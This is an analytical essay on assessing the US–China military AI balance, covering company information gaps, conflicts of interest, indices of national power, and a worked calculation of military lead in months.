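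DeepSeek's open weights make its released models easier to examine than Anthropic's, but they reveal little about the company itself. American intelligence agencies may be able to find some of that missing information. They have less freedom to investigate Anthropic, an American company, so the US government could end up knowing more about DeepSeek's decisions than Anthropic's.

Which missing entries matter most depends on the time frame. For a war next month, the most important are what each side's internal models can do and whether its forces could use them immediately. For a ten-year competition, how each company divides its computing power between research and serving customers may matter more.

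### Trade secrets

Companies have reason to fear that rivals will obtain the information they give the government. Fist and colleagues reply that most leading developers in both countries probably already understand the general technical measures, so publishing them would change little. They accept that some breakthroughs should be shared only with the US government or kept from the public. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization.

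Their reply is convincing for industry averages but weaker for a new training method that only one company knows. But an assessor often doesn't need to know the method. To judge today's balance, it may be enough to know how well the model does a military task, how many copies the company can run, and who may use it. Forecasting the next model would require knowing more, and the company's objection is strong in that case.

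A single government file covering every leading company would also be a valuable target for Chinese spies. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive records at each company and taking away only their own conclusions.

Another problem is that the Pentagon is a customer of these companies. If its negotiators could read what a company had told the assessors about its finances, they would know how long it could hold out in a dispute. The assessors would need to keep these records from the Pentagon staff who buy AI, and the companies would need to trust them to do so.

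### Spying at home

The law leaves room for American intelligence agencies to assess the leading American AI companies. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, issued in 1981, generally gives companies incorporated in the United States the same protection from these agencies as citizens, but it allows the agencies to collect information that is public or that a company agrees to share. The NSA's part in the 2026 testing framework relies on such consent.

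A government needs rules for gathering information in bulk about its own citizens and firms, even when that information is public. *Using Publicly Available Information in American "Whole of Nation" Strategic Competition* (Ford, Halper and McFeely, 2022) examines the governance problems this raises and how to use such information in keeping with American values.

A simpler answer is to give the American half of the work to an office that isn't an intelligence agency, like Marshall's, which studied American forces alongside Soviet ones from 1973 until the Soviet Union collapsed. The testing centre in the Commerce Department could supply evidence about models, while intelligence agencies covered the Chinese companies. Fist and colleagues want those agencies to move their staff who work on Chinese technology into one organisation with shared access to the raw intelligence. A few assessors would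 still need permission to see both halves so that they could compare them.

Direct assessment depends on a company's consent, and a company with something to hide can refuse. Spying on it instead would be wrong as well as illegal in most circumstances. An assessor may have to record what information is missing and say how much it could change the result.

### What companies say about China

Companies know a lot about their Chinese rivals but may profit from making them sound dangerous. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme for human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

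Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Private investment in American AI was almost 12 times China's in 2024, according to Egan and colleagues. Wang's claim could therefore be right only if it covered some narrower kind of spending, which an assessor would have to identify.

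Different companies benefit from different claims. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls them misguided. Their disagreement is useful because each has a reason to point out the other's errors. Transformer also has connections to declare, since its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

The best protection is to ask for evidence that someone else can check. Independent testers can check an American company's claims about an open-weight Chinese model by running the model themselves. Claims about secret Chinese projects are harder to test, but an assessor can keep a record of each company's past warnings and give less weight to companies whose warnings keep turning out wrong. China's published AI+ plan focuses on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention human-level AI. This doesn't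 rule out a secret programme, but anyone who claims that one exists should have to provide other evidence.

### Officials who change sides

General Paul Nakasone retired as director of the NSA in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. His appointment is not evidence that he favoured the company while in office, but his successors now decide which companies' models count as "covered", and they know that such positions exist.

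People also move from AI companies into government. The testing centre's relocated staff would report to two officials, one of whom, Michael Kratsios, is a former managing director of Scale AI. Barring everyone with an industry background from government would be a mistake, because few people understand frontier AI without having worked on it. Ford and Meyerriecks were right to want assessors with business experience.

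Federal law bars officials from working on a "particular matter" that affects a company they are negotiating a job with. A broad comparison of two countries' AI industries may not count as a particular matter, so an assessment office would probably need stricter rules of its own. It could require assessors to give up shares in AI companies, bar them from profiling former employers, and make them wait before joining a company they had assessed. Long waiting periods would make recruitment harder, since the companies pay far more than the government.

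The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, partly because they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they wouldn't be independent of the government, because the Pentagon would choose the centres, already pays several of them, and oversees the NSA, whose judgements they would be checking.

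## Can these factors be combined into one estimate?

Even a complete company profile is a collection of different kinds of facts, such as a lead in months, a number of chips and a list of forbidden uses. Officials usually want to know who is ahead. Analysts have been combining facts about countries into a single figure for national strength since at least 1960, and three publications from 2026 offer ways to do something similar for AI. Nearly all of this work compares whole countries, so the total tends to leave out the company that owns a model and may refuse to supply it. A simple sum in months can account for the company, but only for one military task at a time.

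### Formulas for national power

In 1960 Clifford German added up a country's land, population, industry and military size, and multiplied the total by a factor for nuclear weapons. Ray Cline's formula of 1975 became better known, and the US Army used versions of it to estimate long-range trends:

perceived power = (population and territory + economy + military strength) × (strategy + national will)

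The second bracket multiplies everything in the first, so a judgement about a country's will can outweigh large differences in measured resources. Suppose a country scores 200 for its resources. Its power is 200 if an analyst rates its strategy and will at 1.0 in total, but 120 if another analyst rates them at 0.6. The lower rating has the same effect as losing two-fifths of its people, economy and forces.

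*Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis, Bially and colleagues, 2000) reviewed these formulas for the US Army. An earlier comparison had found that the formulas all put the same countries at the top, and that those with many variables did no better than those with one. It concluded that some analysts had added "needless additional data and arithmetic computation". One scholar thought that total consumption of fuel and electricity was the best single measure. By the same logic, computing capacity alone might rank countries in AI about as well as an index of fifty indicators. But the United States and China would probably come first and second on either list, and that ranking would reveal very little about the balance between them.

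High scores were also poor predictors of victory. Tellis and colleagues cite a study of wars and disputes between 1816 and 1976 in which the militarily stronger side won less than half the time. This conflicts with Skypek's view that the side with more forces usually won. The two may differ because national totals include forces that never reached the fighting. The Soviet Union and Iraq both scored as significant powers before the Soviet Union collapsed and Iraq fought ineffectively.

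Tellis and colleagues proposed a detailed profile of each country instead, with three parts:

- National resources are its technology, enterprise, people, capital and physical resources.
- National performance covers the outside pressures on the country, the state's capacity to direct its society, and the ideas that guide both.
- Military capability covers what the forces receive, how well they convert it into fighting strength, and how proficient they are in combat.

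They intended the profile for studying a few major powers closely, one at a time. They said it would not allow any "automatic computation" of national power, because a formula simple enough for that would omit the detail that intelligence analysts need.

An AI company would appear in all three parts of this profile. Its models are a national resource. The government's ability to use them depends on national performance, which includes how well a state pursues its aims when groups in society resist. How well the armed forces adopt the models is part of military capability. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, American resources stayed the same, but the state's ability to draw on them fell. The profile can show that difference, although it has no rule for how much weight to give the refusal.

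### Choosing the weights

In May 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor, published a four-step method for comparing countries' competitiveness in AI. Analysts choose an outcome that policymakers care about, select indicators, analyse the data and develop policy options. The indicators fall under science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. GAO also separates drivers that help cause the outcome, such as research spending, from signals that show progress towards it, such as the number of patents.

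GAO doesn't rank countries. Its example concerns a country's influence over global AI standards, and it lists better national security as a possible outcome but doesn't work through a military case. GAO also asked experts which factors matter most, and 57 replied. They overwhelmingly chose research as the most important factor in developing AI, followed by data, but their answers were more evenly spread on what matters for deploying it. The survey therefore gives less guidance on how to weight the factors when assessing what armies can use than when assessing who builds the best models.

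The method used to combine the indicators can change which country ranks higher. GAO explains that some methods let strength in one area offset weakness in another, while others require a minimum in every area. Suppose country A scores 90 for the quality of its companies' models and 20 for its government's access to them, while country B scores 50 for both (these scores are invented). A leads by 55 to 50 on a simple average, but B leads by 50 to 20 if each country is judged by its lower score. With a weighted average, A leads only if model quality carries more than about 43 per cent of the weight.

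The lower score is probably the better guide for a war that starts next month, because a model that the forces cannot use adds nothing to their strength. The average becomes more reasonable for a competition lasting ten years, since A's excellent companies may matter more over that period than its present difficulty in using their models. But an average can hide the bottleneck, and Harrison refused to combine his measures of mobilization for much the same reason.

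GAO sensibly recommends that analysts test whether the result holds under different weights, break the total down so readers can see what produced it, and pay more attention to large gaps than to small numerical differences. These precautions would show that the two methods in the example give different results, but they can't determine which one suits a military question.

The framework covers broad trends in AI rather than the software or hardware of particular organisations. It represents companies through totals, such as the number of notable models, private investment and the number of AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion. Those totals would have barely changed on the day Anthropic refused the Pentagon. They also count three notable models the same whether they come from one company or three, even though a single refusal could make all three unavailable if they come from one company.

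### Which computers belong to the nation?

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, start with hardware. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI, and they build their model up from the server cabinet to the data centre and then to the whole country. They measure national power in AI with four figures:

- the computing power available for running AI
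- the number of frontier models in the newest generation
- the number in the last three generations
- the number across all generations

The idea of generations comes from fighter aircraft, where a small fleet of new planes may defeat a larger fleet of old ones. It fits AI less well because copying a new model costs almost nothing. An air force keeps flying older planes because it cannot afford to replace them all at once, but an army with enough hardware has little reason to keep most of its old models. The count across all generations is therefore better evidence of a country's experience in building models than of its present strength. A country also gets more credit if a company releases three similar versions of a model instead of one. Clancy and Naugle assume that five frontier models make a generation, and they say this number is arbitrary.

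They measure sovereignty with two ratios, one for computing power and one for models:

sovereign share = what the nation controls ÷ everything the nation can use

For example, if an ally has 2 units of computing power at home and rents 6 from American companies, its sovereign share is 2 ÷ 8, or 25 per cent. This figure would have been a useful warning before June 2026, when an American order cut allied users off from Fable 5.

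The main result is a diagram of causes and effects rather than a ranking. AI grows quickly while a country has plenty of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, then slows when one of them runs short. More chips would therefore do little for a country whose data centres were already short of electricity. Governments can try to expand the scarce input at home and attack it abroad. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf are the clearest example of such an attack so far.

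Clancy and Naugle have no variable for a company that refuses to work for the military. This matters because a few companies hold so much of the hardware. Their supplementary material lists eleven large data centres, ten in the United States and one belonging to Alibaba. The Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana has about a sixth of the computing power of the ten American sites. On their measures it would count fully towards American power, whether or not Anthropic would work for the Pentagon. They also set one national split of computing power between training and running models, although in the United States each company decides its own.

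For their totals, they assume that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 4,000 trillion operations a second, roughly twice the figure Epoch AI uses. The difference cancels out in the sovereignty ratios, but comparing their totals with Epoch AI's would make American capacity look about twice as large.

A similar ratio could measure a government's access to companies on its own territory. If American companies had 10 units of computing power and would supply 6 of them in a particular war, the assured share would be 60 per cent. That share might be higher for defending Taiwan's networks and lower for an unpopular intervention, so it would have to be estimated separately for each plausible war.

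### Will a lead grow or fade?

A small lead that keeps growing could eventually matter more than a large one that fades. Tellis and colleagues thought that leading the most important new industries gave a country the best basis for military power, but they found that such leads had never been permanent, because other countries copied the leader and made their own inventions. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines whether AI that can do all human work could be an exception.

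He models two competing blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use, hardware and capital, which together produce a gap in income. The follower can close these gaps by copying and investing. The leader can widen them, because using AI teaches it how to build better AI, better AI is used more widely, and the extra income buys more hardware. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when these effects outpace the follower's copying and investing, and the follower can no longer catch up by ordinary means.

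This can happen even if AI does not speed up its own development. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if:

learning from use × extra use from better AI > follower's catch-up rate in quality × follower's catch-up rate in use

In an example where progress has stalled, Sytsma sets the two rates on the left at 0.05 and 0.1, and both catch-up rates at 0.25. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the lead fades. In another example, he sets both rates on the left at 0.9 and both catch-up rates at 0.2. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, and the lead keeps growing over the twenty years he simulates. Scarce hardware doesn't stop this growth, because the leader spends part of its extra income on more hardware.

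He then ran 4,000 simulations with most of the rates drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. In the rest, the system favoured the leader, but the gap stayed smaller than that.

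These shares are not real-world probabilities. In 96 per cent of the 100-fold cases, better AI directly accelerated the development of still better AI. Sytsma let the strength of that effect range from −0.3 to 0.5, so the range alone made it positive in about five-eighths of the simulations. His counts imply that roughly 78 per cent of the simulations with a positive effect reached a 100-fold gap, against 5 or 6 per cent of the others. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI will accelerate its own development in this way, and Sytsma assumed the likelihood of that rather than estimating it from the simulations.

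Lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 made extreme gaps more common, but the lead still faded in about a fifth of the simulations. The number of months between American and Chinese models may therefore matter less than the forces that widen or close the gap, which deserve at least as much of an assessor's attention.

Sytsma tested strong measures by the follower to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, starting when the income gap reached five to one. These measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-accelerating AI, but in only about 12 per cent of the cases with it.

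The model does not include companies as actors. Each bloc owns its technology, so no company can refuse a government or sell to the other side. The model also turns part of the leader's income into hardware at a fixed rate, whereas a real company has to find investors to pay for it. This could matter because a company that is losing money, as OpenAI was in 2026, might lose investors' confidence and have its funding interrupted even while its technology was improving. Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would become military dominance.

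### A worked example in months

None of these frameworks estimates how much of a particular company's lead would reach the armed forces. The sum below does so in a simple way. It is an illustration rather than a published method, and all its numbers are invented:

military lead = company lead − months lost to copying + rival's fielding delay − own fielding delay

Suppose an American company finishes a model that a rival country's companies would need 7 months to match on their own. Copying saves them 2 months, so they match it in month 5. The rival's forces take another 9 months to field the matching model, so they have it in month 14. American forces take 12 months to field the original, so the American military lead is 2 months.

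The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Sum | Military lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 − 2 + 9 − 12 | 2 months |
| The company's lead grows to 10 months | 10 − 2 + 9 − 12 | 5 months |
| The company prevents all copying | 7 − 0 + 9 − 12 | 4 months |
| American forces field the model in 6 months | 7 − 2 + 9 − 6 | 8 months |
| The rival's forces field it in 4 months | 7 − 2 + 4 − 12 | −3 months |
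| The company refuses the use, and the best substitute is 3 months behind | 4 − 2 + 9 − 12 | −1 month |
| The company publishes the weights at once | 7 − 7 + 9 − 12 | −3 months |

When the company refuses, American forces have to wait until month 3 for another company's model and do not field it until month 15, a month after the rival. The country still has the best model in the world, and a national index would show no change. The month 15 date assumes that the forces can field the substitute as quickly as the original. If the company refused after the forces had connected its model to their networks, they might lose several more months.

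When the company publishes the weights, both sides have the model on the first day. The rival fields it in month 9 and American forces in month 12. Publishing the weights hurts the American position so much here because American forces take longer to field the model. If they could field it in 6 months, they would still be 3 months ahead.

With these numbers, halving the American fielding delay gains 6 months, three times as much as ending all copying. An official with a limited budget could use the sum to compare the two policies, although the answer would change if copying saved the rival more time.

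The starting result of 2 months is also less certain than it looks. Suppose the company lead could be wrong by 2 months, the effect of copying by 1, and each fielding delay by 3. If the errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root:

√(2² + 1² + 3² + 3²) = √23 ≈ 4.8

The military lead is then 2 months, give or take about 5, so the assessor cannot be confident about which side is ahead. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two fielding delays, so measuring the company's models better would barely help. Even if the assessor knew the company lead exactly, the combined error would only fall to about 4.4 months.

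### What the sum leaves out

The sum leaves out the quantity of computing power. American forces might field a model two months before a rival but have enough hardware to run only a thousand copies, while the rival can run fifty thousand. For a task such as translating intercepted messages, the extra copies could matter more than the two-month lead. The assessor should record the number of copies alongside the lead, because there is no sensible way to convert copies into months.

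The lead also has to be calculated separately for each task. If both sides can start using a new model to find software flaws within a month, the fielding delays cancel and the American lead is 7 − 2 + 1 − 1, or 5 months. For planning air strikes, the lead might still be 2 months. An official might wrongly apply the average, 3.5 months, to both tasks.

Measuring a lead in months assumes that progress is fairly steady. A 2-month lead means very little if nothing important happened in that time, but a great deal if it included a discovery like the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. The side that is behind on average could also make such a discovery. An assessor can look for areas where a sudden advance would be especially dangerous, but a forecast based on the usual gap between models will miss it.

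The easiest mistake is to subtract copying twice. Published estimates of the Chinese lag compare existing models, some of which may have learned from American ones. Suppose testers observe a lag of 7 months, and it would have been 9 without copying. The correct sum is then 9 − 2 + 9 − 12, which gives a military lead of 4 months. Subtracting another 2 from the observed 7 would halve the American lead to 2 months. An assessor who starts from an observed lag should subtract only copying that has not yet affected that lag, such as a theft of weights the rival has not yet used.

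### One figure or several judgements?

The best argument for a single figure is that it allows comparison over time. If an assessor does the same calculation every year and the result falls from 2 months to −1, something has probably changed, even if both results are wrong by several months, because a constant error does not affect the trend. The CIA's later estimates of the Soviet military burden were useful in this way, because they got the direction right even though the level was wrong.

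A formula also requires assessors to state their assumptions. An assessor who uses one to argue that the United States is comfortably ahead in military AI must state how long American forces take to field a model and how much time the rival gains by copying. Two assessors who disagree can then find the number on which they differ and look for evidence about it. Net assessment has often lacked this discipline because it has no set method. If assessors refuse to calculate anything, officials will still form an overall impression, which nobody can check.

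But the factors do not combine in the same way in every war. Tellis and colleagues observe that existing forces may decide a short conflict, while in a long struggle between roughly equal powers the ability to mobilize resources matters at least as much. An index with fixed weights will be wrong for at least one of these kinds of war. A company's refusal is even harder to average. If an assessor sees a 30 per cent chance that the company will refuse, the expected lead in the worked example is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1), or 1.1 months. The actual result will be either a 2-month lead or a 1-month lag, and a commander preparing for war needs to know about both possibilities rather than their average.

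A total is also of little use for diagnosis, which is what Marshall wanted from a net assessment. If a country's score falls from 60 to 55, the cause could be a dispute with a supplier, a theft of model weights or a shortage of electricity, and each has a different remedy. A published score can also become a target. A government trying to raise it might subsidise more models when its forces mainly need more engineers to install the ones they have.

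The case for separate judgements is stronger, provided assessors do not treat every situation as unique. Tellis and colleagues warn that attention to context can turn into "ad hocism", leaving no general standard for comparison. They describe a compromise in which analysts use a few fixed measures, each for its own area. For AI, an assessor could choose perhaps five military tasks within specified wars, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software or planning supplies during a blockade of Taiwan. Each year the assessor would calculate the lead in each task the same way, and record how many copies of its AI models each side could run and which companies could refuse to cooperate.

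This would give officials a comparison over time without requiring them to trust a national total. Choosing the tasks would still take judgement, and the assessor would have to add new ones as models became capable of them. The old tasks should stay on the list for several years, because an assessor free to drop them could remove those where their own country was falling behind.
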